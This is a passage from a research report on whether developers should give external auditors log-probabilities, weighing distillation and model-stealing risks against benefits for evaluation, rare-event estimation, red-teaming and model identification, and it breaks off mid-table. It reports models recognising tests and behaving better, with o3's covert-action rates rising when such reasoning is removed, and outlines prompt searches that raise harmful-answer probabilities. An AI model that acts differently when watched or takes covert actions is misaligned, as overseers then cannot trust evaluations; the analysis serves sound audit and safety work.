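In 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused the company of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee. It wrote that Chinese companies had moved from extracting reasoning to multi-stage processes that combine generated training data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences between answers, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Lawfare reports that Google also said that month that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property.

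Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence". Lawfare describes a later letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign involving more than 25,000 accounts.

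OpenAI's most recent accusation, on 30 September 2026, was against Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes the campaign, which aimed to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning.

| Accuser | Accused | Reported scale | What the accuser says the campaign targeted |
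|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grades for other answers, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use, vision and later reasoning |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Not specified in Lawfare's account |
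| OpenAI | Moonshot | Up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July 2026 | Hidden reasoning |

The US government supports the developers. A White House memo in April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

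China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict its models. Computer Weekly notes that the American developers also face widespread accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

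The evidence for how much the campaigns achieved is weaker than the evidence that someone sent the queries. For example, the agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025.

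It is also unclear from OpenAI's account what effect the Moonshot campaign had. The campaign allegedly began on 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The peak OpenAI describes came more than a week after the release, so the requests at that peak can't have helped train that version. OpenAI isn't certain that everyone involved belonged to the same group, though it believes a core group had links to Moonshot. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation.

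Where these accounts describe what the campaigns collected, they describe text: answers, code, grades and reasoning. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention log-probabilities. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's observation that unauthorised distillers often have only a model's outputs, while a company distilling its own model can also use its probabilities or hidden states. The accused companies could take only what the services offered, so this doesn't show that they would have had no use for log-probabilities.

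### How much risk the scores add

Log-probabilities mainly make each query more informative for a competitor who already has text access. If the gain in the web-text experiments carried over to a teacher's answers, the competitor could train a copy with perhaps a quarter to a half of the data. The campaigns that Anthropic describes suggest that companies can already collect millions of answers, so this saving would be useful to them but wouldn't give them a new ability.

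An auditor's data would contribute little by comparison. The large evaluation considered earlier would produce 8,400 answers. The Alibaba campaign allegedly involved more than 3,000 times as many exchanges, and DeepSeek used almost 100 times as many examples for its distilled R1 models. Even if log-probabilities made each answer as useful as four text-only answers, the evaluation would still be a small training set. It might be valuable if it covered a rare skill or included reasoning that customers never see. But most of the value of that reasoning would probably be in the text, so the developer would lose nearly as much if the auditor had no log-probabilities.

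Live access for on-policy distillation is a more serious concern than stored results, because the Qwen figures suggest that a teacher's scores can do more than reduce the amount of training data needed. The thief would have to keep sending the student's new answers to the teacher throughout training, so the risk depends on how many texts the interface will score and for how long.

These estimates rest on indirect evidence. To settle the matter, someone would need to train two identical students on the same answers from a strong reasoning model, give only one of them the log-probabilities as well, and repeat this with different numbers of answers and with a student from another model family. None of the comparisons described here does this. Anshumann and colleagues use web text as their baseline, Ghita and colleagues change the training method along with the signal, and *Efficient Knowledge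 Distillation for LLMs* and Gharami and colleagues report no text-trained student. Anshumann and colleagues' largest student has 3 billion parameters, which they name as a limitation, although they expect the benefits to grow with size. A developer who cites distillation as a reason to withhold log-probabilities from auditors therefore has evidence that they help a thief, but no measurement of how much they help at the scale of a frontier model.

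## What can auditors learn from log-probabilities that sampled text does not show?

Withholding log-probabilities also limits what auditors can learn. With them, an auditor can measure test scores more precisely, estimate the probability of answers too rare to appear in testing, search more efficiently for prompts that make a model misbehave, and check whether the model has changed. None of these uses needs anything close to full output vectors, unless the auditor checks for changes by identifying the model from the subspace its outputs occupy.

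| Use | Scores the auditor needs | Could they reveal the hidden dimension? |
|---|---|---|
| More precise test scores | A few named tokens, such as the answer letters | No, if the list of tokens is short and fixed |
| Probability of a rare answer | Each token of a text the auditor supplies | Only with millions of requests |
| Search for harmful prompts | A few named tokens, or each token of a supplied text | As for the two uses above |
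| Identifying the model by its subspace | More than h tokens at each position | Yes, always |

Letting auditors score texts they supply carries some risk, because an auditor could rebuild an output vector by sending the same prompt many times with a different next token each time. Measuring a hidden dimension of 4,096 this way would take about 17 million scored texts.

### More precise test scores

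Suppose a multiple-choice test has 100 questions. The model answers half of them correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, so its expected score is 60%. An auditor who samples one answer per question will rarely get exactly 60%, because the sampled answers vary by chance. The score also depends on the choice of questions, which may be easier or harder than others the auditor could have asked.

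Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of noise:

standard error = √((variance between questions + variance from sampling) / number of questions)

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 are each 0.3 away from their average, so the variance between questions is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance from sampling is p(1 − p) for each question, which is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, or 0.15 on average. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24, so the standard error is √(0.24 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If the auditor instead averages the probabilities of the correct letters, the sampling variance disappears and the standard error falls to √(0.09 / 100), or 3.0 points. With one sampled answer each, the auditor would need 267 questions to be this precise.

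An auditor who sees only text can come close to the precision of log-probabilities by asking each question several times. Ten answers per question reduce the standard error to 3.2 points, but this takes 1,000 answers instead of 100 log-probability readings. That is affordable when the answers are short, so in this case log-probabilities mostly save money.

Log-probabilities matter more when an auditor wants to detect a small change. Suppose the auditor asks the same 100 questions before and after the developer updates the model. With one sampled answer per question each time, chance alone would typically move the score by about 5.5 points, enough to hide a real two-point drop. With log-probabilities, the auditor can measure the drop on these questions directly.

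Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, reduces the variation between repeated tests, but it can also change the score. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. If each question in the example had only two options, the model would get all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong, and would score 50% instead of 60%. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this reason, and recommends using next-token probabilities wherever the test allows it.

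Log-probabilities can show knowledge that a refusal hides. Suppose a model refuses a multiple-choice question 98% of the time but gives the correct letter a probability of 1.7% and the three wrong letters 0.3% in total. The correct letter has 85% of the probability among the four, which suggests that the model knows the answer. A list of the 20 most likely tokens would usually include all four letters, whereas an auditor who only sees sampled text would see a letter about once in 50 attempts.

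### The probability of rare answers

If a model gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Users of a popular model could easily send that many similar requests.

Log-probabilities let the auditor measure the probability of an answer without waiting for the model to produce it. The auditor supplies the prompt and the answer together, the model processes the text once, and the interface returns the log-probability of each token in the answer. Suppose the answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02, each given the tokens before it. Their product is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Adding the log-probabilities (−2.30, −3.00, −2.30 and −3.91) gives −11.51, which is the logarithm of the same number.

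This requires an interface that scores any text the auditor submits. On-policy distillation relies on the same feature, but a thief would have to use it far more than an auditor would.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances and had a version of Claude trained without refusals write 100,000 queries about each. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful answer, or the most informative word in that answer. Estimating these probabilities by sampling 300,000 answers per query would have required 300 million answers for just 1,000 queries.

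Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 11.5, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied the negative logarithm by 5/6. The method assumes that this ratio stays the same. It therefore predicts 9.6 for 10,000 queries and 8.0 for 100,000 queries, and 8.0 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3,000. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

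Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of model and test size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. Forecasts also varied with the queries in the test, since they depend on only ten of them.

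### When the auditor can't write the answer in advance

Scoring a fixed answer works only if the auditor knows what to look for. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. The researchers made an unsafe version of the model, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

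For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. An auditor who took 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

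The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But Angell and colleagues made the unsafe versions by adding a chosen vector to the model's internal activations, which requires white-box access. They mention prompting as another option. An auditor with log-probabilities could sample answers using a prompt that makes the model more compliant, then remove the prompt and score the same answers again. The reported savings don't show how well prompting would work.

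They also measured how much a tester can miss by looking at a single answer. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
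| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Log-probabilities can't correct these mistakes because they measure how likely an answer is, not whether it is harmful.

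*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even rarer outputs, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. For a 1-in-a-billion output, an auditor would need about three billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some of the methods the paper compares use activations, so they need more than log-probabilities.

Better sampling can also reduce the need for log-probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause at intervals and give more of the remaining samples to partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling, on both small and large models. An auditor might be able to do this without log-probabilities if a separate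 judge ranked the partial answers and the interface could continue them.

### Searching for prompts that make the model fail

Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find its failures, but an auditor who sees only text learns little from failed attacks. Suppose the model refuses each of two versions of a prompt all 100 times it is tried. The log-probabilities show that the chance of a compliant opening is 1 in 1,000,000 for the first version and 1 in 10,000 for the second, so the auditor should continue with the second. Without log-probabilities, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers to the second version for a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant opening.

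An automated search repeatedly makes a small change to the prompt, checks whether the probability of the unwanted answer has risen, and keeps the change if it has. The search needs the log-probabilities of a few named tokens or of one supplied answer. The auditor still has to sample full answers at the end, because a model can begin as if it will comply and then refuse.

Auditors often use other language models to write attacks, and Jones and colleagues suggest that scores can also help them decide how much computing time to give each one. A model whose attacks look weak in a small test could still produce the most dangerous attack in a much larger run, if the highest probabilities rise quickly with the number of attempts. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts made automated red-teaming more efficient by dividing computing time better between the attacking models.

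Some benefits of grey-box access for red-teaming require more than log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues write that grey-box access can reveal vulnerabilities that sampling misses, but the techniques they name are fine-tuning and attacks on the model's internal vectors. An auditor can't carry out either with log-probabilities alone. A developer who offers only log-probabilities therefore provides a small part of the access this argument supports.

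### Checking which model is answering

An audit is useful only if the auditor tested the model that people use. A researcher interviewed for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) described complaints that models in OpenAI's API had been swapped without warning, sometimes halfway through an analysis.

An auditor can detect that a model has changed, though not what changed, by recording the log-probabilities of a few fixed tokens for a few fixed prompts and repeating the queries later. If an update lowered the probability of "Paris" in the first toy model from 83.9% to 82%, an auditor with log-probabilities would see it in one query, after allowing for the small rounding differences that some APIs show between identical queries. An auditor with only text would need thousands of answers from before and after the update. The check is safe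 for the developer because twenty fixed tokens can't reveal a hidden dimension larger than 20.

Finlayson and colleagues get more information from the subspace in which all of a model's outputs lie. In the second toy model, the logit of C is always the sum of those of A and B, and the logit of D is always A minus B. An auditor who has learned these two rules can test any later output:

| Later output (A, B, C, D) | Do the rules hold? | Likely explanation |
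|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 6, 4) | Yes | The last layer is the same |
| (5, 1, 6, 4.1) | No, D should be 4 | The last layer has changed, or another model is answering |

The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt for this, because the rules hold for every prompt. If the auditor does repeat a prompt, comparing the logits as well as the subspace narrows down the cause:

| Logits for the same prompt | Subspace | Interpretation by Finlayson and colleagues |
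|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The researchers tested whether an output can identify the version of a model that produced it. They used Pythia-70M, whose developers saved many copies during training. They took an output from the copy saved at training step 120,000 and tried to reproduce it by combining outputs from one copy at a time. This worked only with the copy that had produced the output, and failed even with the copies saved just before and after it. They left an efficient method for detecting LoRA updates to future work.

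The test is much better at confirming a match than at ruling one out. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to share a subspace by accident. But a company that secretly used someone else's open model could hide its origin by fine-tuning it slightly, which would change the subspace. A matching subspace also doesn't prove that the whole model is the same, because a developer could retrain every layer except the last. To confirm that the public model is the one they tested, auditors would also need to compare the logits, which requires scores from both the public service and the audit interface.

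The data an auditor needs to learn a model's rules also reveals the model's hidden dimension and its last layer, up to the unknown matrix G. A developer therefore can't allow this check without disclosing that information.

### Many wordings of the same behaviour

The probability of one exact harmful answer is only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, because a model can express the same dangerous instructions in many ways. If there are 10,000 versions, each with a probability of 1 in a billion, each looks negligible, but together they have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Measuring the probability of a keyword instead of the whole answer gives higher values, but assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

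Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even an exact measurement for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the model's behavior with other wordings, so an auditor still has to test many prompts.

### Reasoning before the answer

Miller's method for removing sampling noise applies only when the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise, the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning, which varies from one attempt to the next.

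Suppose a model finds the right approach to a problem 70% of the time. It gives the correct answer with probability 0.99 after a right approach and 0.02 after a wrong one. Its overall chance of success is about 70%, but an auditor who reads the probability of the correct answer after one attempt at the reasoning will see either 0.99 or 0.02. This reading is nearly as noisy as checking whether the answer was right, with a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 0.46, so the auditor still has to sample the reasoning many times.

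Scoring a rare answer has the same problem. The auditor would have to average the answer's probability over many chains of reasoning, including unlikely ones that could make it much more probable. If the developer hides the reasoning, the auditor can't tell which chains these are. This limits the value of log-probabilities for current frontier models, which work out much of their answer in the reasoning. Log-probabilities remain more informative for short answers without reasoning, or for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

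### Models that recognise a test

A log-probability shows what the model would do in the situation the prompt describes. If the model recognises the prompt as a test and behaves better because of it, auditors will measure the probability of a harmful answer precisely, but that probability will be lower than in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) bases its case for greater access on evaluation awareness, the problem that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Measuring the original rates more precisely would not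 have revealed this effect.

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned in 0.8% of cases that it might be in a test. Analysis of its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. A method that translates activations into text later found such signs 16% of the time when the model hadn't mentioned a test. The last two figures depend on how well the methods interpret activations, but log-probabilities alone provide no comparable way to look for unspoken awareness.

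Apollo Research asks that external evaluators get, at a minimum, unedited reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the developer can. It mentions logits only when describing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes them as one form of access for a developer's own evaluators. Its argument therefore doesn't show that auditors need full output vectors, and granting these would leave its main requests unmet. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it evaluates models for the leading developers. Its proposal also draws partly on an unpublished paper.

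### The case for black-box access

Charnock and colleagues say that black-box access already lets auditors find dangerous capabilities, unsafe tendencies and ways around safeguards before a model's release, while giving the developer strong security. They think it may be enough for minor updates and for models that pose little systemic risk. A developer could therefore argue that text access is the minimum auditors need and that any further access needs a specific justification.

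Their definition of black-box access is broad enough that it can include the model's unedited reasoning, a version without safety training, copies saved during training, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. This covers two of the items on Apollo Research's list without any log-probabilities. For many audits, these forms of access would probably reveal more than log-probabilities from a model with all its safeguards in place.

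Charnock and colleagues don't recommend black-box access for every audit, however. Sampling can't cover every possible prompt, and its results depend on how skilfully the auditor draws out the model's abilities. They also describe black-box methods as unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Log-probabilities give auditors more information from each prompt, which reduces the coverage problem but doesn't solve it.

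### How often researchers use logits

The best evidence of researchers' demand for logits comes from Bucknall and Trager, who reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. In the papers they reviewed, logits and probabilities were particularly common in research on robustness, which studies how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs. Research on evaluation usually needed little more than sampled text and access to related models of different sizes. The interviews don't provide a count of how many researchers need logits.

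In the interviews, researchers said they could still do much useful evaluation with text alone. One complained that it was expensive to collect enough answers for statistically significant results. Log-probabilities would reduce that cost on tests with short answers. Several expected future evaluations to need deeper access, but mostly for methods of studying a model's internal workings.

Bucknall and Trager nevertheless recommend that developers show logits to sufficiently trusted researchers. Output probabilities are useful in robustness research and necessary for calculating cross-entropy loss and perplexity. Those two metrics need only the log-probability of each token in a given text. Bucknall and Trager also recommend giving researchers no more access than a project requires. For most of the uses described here, that would mean selected log-probabilities, not full output vectors.

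The review is a weak guide to what auditors need today. It covers papers collected in April 2023, before reasoning models became common, and only seven of them concern robustness. It also counts the kinds of access researchers used, which depended partly on what access they could get. In five of the 15 evaluation papers, researchers studied models only through an API, where the developer had already decided which scores to return.

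## What access do auditors get, and how do the parties judge the risk?

Charnock and colleagues reviewed public reports on external evaluations of frontier models for their January 2026 paper. They name no auditor that received log-probabilities or logits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists logits among what evaluators may need, but gives developers broad discretion to decide when they are needed. Two assessments from 2026 treat the security risk as moderate or manageable, but neither measures how much logits or log-probabilities add to the risk of ordinary text access.

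### What public reports show

Most external evaluators get black-box access, according to Charnock and colleagues, sometimes with the model's reasoning. The terms differ from one evaluation to the next. Evaluators often can't verify what the developer tells them about the model, and they usually have days rather than weeks. Charnock and colleagues and Apollo Research describe these arrangements, among others:

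| Auditor | Developer | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's assurance that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings |
| Apollo Research | Anthropic | A week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | The ability to edit o3's reasoning, in a joint research project |
| UK AISI | Anthropic | A week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
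| UK AISI and US CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Several versions of the safety filters, with their scores, design details and known weaknesses |

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) and US CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) are government bodies.

The filter scores in the last row are classifiers' estimates of how likely a prompt or an answer is to be dangerous. They are easy to confuse with log-probabilities, but they don't show how likely the main model was to choose each token, so an auditor couldn't use them to find that model's width. Editing o3's reasoning also required more than ordinary black-box access, but Apollo Research could do it without seeing any scores.

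Charnock and colleagues write that frontier developers have let outsiders see log-probabilities. They cite an OpenAI publication from 2023, when any paying customer could request the five most likely tokens. This shows that OpenAI once considered the practice acceptable, but it isn't evidence of what auditors receive today.

The arrangements in the table cover only a few evaluations, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that UK AISI alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information, which may not match what companies provide in private. An auditor could have received log-probabilities under a confidential agreement without either side mentioning it.

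It is clearer that developers' own teams can do more than outside evaluators. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then found more of certain kinds of bad behaviour. Charnock and colleagues found no case of external evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. Apollo says it has worked on pre-release evaluations with all the frontier developers, but in May 2026 it was still asking for unedited reasoning and fine-tuning as part of a minimum standard. This suggests that evaluators can't count on getting either.

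The short evaluation periods would hinder auditors more than someone trying to steal the last layer. A week may be too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, but a single long answer with full output vectors can be enough to measure a model's width. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who can't offer more time could partly compensate by providing logits or log-probabilities, since evaluators would then need fewer samples.

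### Why developers withhold the scores

OpenAI and Google changed their public APIs in 2024 in response to Carlini and colleagues' attack. This is the clearest case of model stealing leading companies to restrict scores. But the companies were protecting themselves against anonymous customers who could send millions of queries, so we can't infer from the change whether they would refuse the same data to an auditor under contract.

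The later restrictions on GPT-6 and the newer Gemini models are harder to interpret, because neither OpenAI's instructions nor the reply on Google's forum gives model stealing as the reason.

For audits, the evidence is mainly other people's accounts of what developers fear. Hurel and colleagues write that AI companies want to prevent leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and damage to their models. This account deserves some weight because staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops behind the report. But it covers every kind of access, including to weights and training data. Neither Hurel and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues quote a developer who refused an auditor logits because of the attack on the last layer.

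Outside researchers also give reasons for limited access that have little to do with theft. Bucknall and Trager attributed developers' restrictions on frontier models in 2023 to commercial interests and growing concern about misuse. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK government reported in September 2025 that evaluators struggled to get information because of commercial sensitivity, security and privacy risks, and a lack of established practices for sharing it.

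Staff time is another plausible reason. Charnock and colleagues point out that company staff have to build the safeguards for deeper access and oversee the evaluation, and that those with the right experience may be busy. Longer evaluations can also delay a release. Returning log-probabilities only requires a setting in standard software such as vLLM, but a developer with its own serving system may have to add the feature, check it for security problems and agree on terms with the auditor.

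Developers may also want to hide a model's reasoning. A list of the most likely tokens at each step would largely reveal that reasoning, so a company that hides it from customers has to hide those log-probabilities too. This could explain some of the restrictions on public APIs, although the company could still return log-probabilities for the final answer. It isn't a reason to withhold log-probabilities from an auditor who already sees the unedited reasoning.

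Secrecy about training data is a more speculative motive. If a model gives every token of a long, unusual passage a very high probability, that passage may have been in its training data. A developer in a copyright dispute might not want outsiders to be able to run this check. This is a guess about developers' motives, based only on what log-probabilities measure.

A developer's reason for objecting determines which measures would help. A developer worried about theft could reduce the number of scores or control where the auditor stores them. Those measures wouldn't help a developer that lacks the staff to run the interface, and might make the shortage worse.

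### What the EU's code of practice requires

The most specific rule on auditors' access is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers can follow the Code or show compliance with the Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to demand access to a model, were due to start a year later.

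The Code's safety chapter applies to models that could pose "systemic risk", such as by helping someone carry out a chemical attack or a large cyberattack. Developers who sign the Code must give evaluation teams adequate access to these models, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". The clause doesn't mention log-probabilities, but they seem to count as raw outputs.

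Apollo Research describes this clause as a rule for a developer's in-house evaluators. But a separate clause in the Code requires developers to give independent external evaluators adequate access too, and refers back to the same list. An external auditor can therefore use the Code to argue for logits, at least when the evaluation needs them.

A developer can also use the Code to argue against giving auditors deeper access. Under the Code, developers are expected to consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions. They can ask external evaluators to have information-security procedures and to agree to protect confidential information. They don't need an external evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

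The Code lists different access requirements after release. Developers must give a sufficient number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The list doesn't include logits. Checking whether the public model still matches the tested one may require scores from the public service, and auditors can't rely on this clause to get them.

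Another clause bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the tests, since a developer who could read them might train the next model to pass. But it also means a developer needs the auditor's agreement before searching the auditor's queries for signs of model extraction.

### Three levels of appropriate access

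The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Developers can achieve this through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to three levels of access:

| Level | Term in the Code | What evaluators can do with the model | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best practice | Query it, read its reasoning, test versions saved during training or without safety training, and switch filters off | None |
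| 2 | State of the art | Also fine-tune it, change how it samples tokens and see how its filters respond | Log-probabilities |
| 3 | More innovative | Also see and change its activations, fine-tune it with their own training objective and inspect its filters directly | Full access to logits |

They suggest level 2 for a model much more capable than its predecessor. They reserve level 3 for cases such as a release that depends on the evaluation's results, or for models that technical safeguards can protect.

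Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum under the Code. On this reading, a developer could withhold every score and still provide acceptable access for some models. But they warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, isn't necessarily enough to comply. The Code also requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art. If the best available test for a risk uses log-probabilities, a developer offering only level 1 could struggle to show that its access was adequate.

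This is one group's interpretation of the Code, which is vague. Apollo Research wants official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, which suggests that the Code doesn't settle the question. Apollo's own minimum standard includes intermediate activations, which Charnock and colleagues include only at level 3.

The line between levels 2 and 3 is also a poor guide to the risk of theft. It separates log-probabilities from logits, but a complete set of log-probabilities reveals the model's width just as well. The risk depends much more on how many tokens the scores cover, which level 2 does not limit. An auditor who receives the log-probabilities of four answer letters and one who receives those of all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would both have level 2 access, but only the second could recover the last layer from ordinary test results.

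A developer could therefore meet the description of level 2 with a short, fixed list of named tokens. Auditors could use that to measure multiple-choice scores precisely, but not to score whole texts.

### Rules and standards outside the EU

American rules appear less specific in evaluators' accounts. Apollo Research argues that poor access could undermine the aims of California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the US defence authorisation act for 2026, but the only access terms it quotes come from the EU's Code. It suggests that the US government add access requirements to the evaluation standards it uses when buying frontier AI. Those requirements would bind only developers who want to sell to the government.

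Hurel and colleagues report that CAISI's tests depend on voluntary agreements with developers. They found no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models and described developers' decisions as ad hoc. Giving log-probabilities to one auditor therefore doesn't commit a developer to giving them to the next.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for external evaluations, requires enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each kind of access is necessary, so auditors have to explain which measurement they want to make and why the model's text output isn't enough. They could make a good case for log-probabilities when estimating the chance of a very rare answer, but a much weaker one when testing whether the model can complete a long task.

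Apollo Research proposes a different rule, which it calls access parity. External evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluation relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. A developer whose staff used log-probabilities in a safety test would therefore have to justify withholding them from an auditor. The rule would work only if auditors knew how the internal tests were done, and it wouldn't help them get log-probabilities if the developer's staff hadn't used them.

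### How serious researchers think the risk is

Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than black-box access, and give the discovery of a model's hidden dimension as an example. But they conclude that level 2 is "unlikely to pose significant security risks" and is clearly feasible for frontier developers today. They expect API access, secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements to deal with the remaining risks, so the two statements are compatible if these safeguards work. Their conclusion is an informed opinion, because they don't estimate how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do.

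It also rests partly on a mistake about what access the attacks need. Citing Carlini and colleagues, they list the recovery of a model's embedding layer among the dangers of white-box access to activations and gradients. But that attack needed only log-probabilities and logit bias, so the danger begins at level 2 if the log-probabilities cover enough tokens. This probably doesn't overturn the conclusion, because a thief can do little with the last layer alone, but level 2 exposes more than they suggest.

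Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators often work for several competing companies and could accidentally pass on what they learn. The hidden dimension is particularly easy to pass on because it is a single number, which an employee could remember even if the data were deleted after the audit.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks more systematically. They drew on 39 experts and held three workshops between October and December 2025 with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project, though the report doesn't necessarily represent its views. The result is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. These are some of its ratings:

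| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
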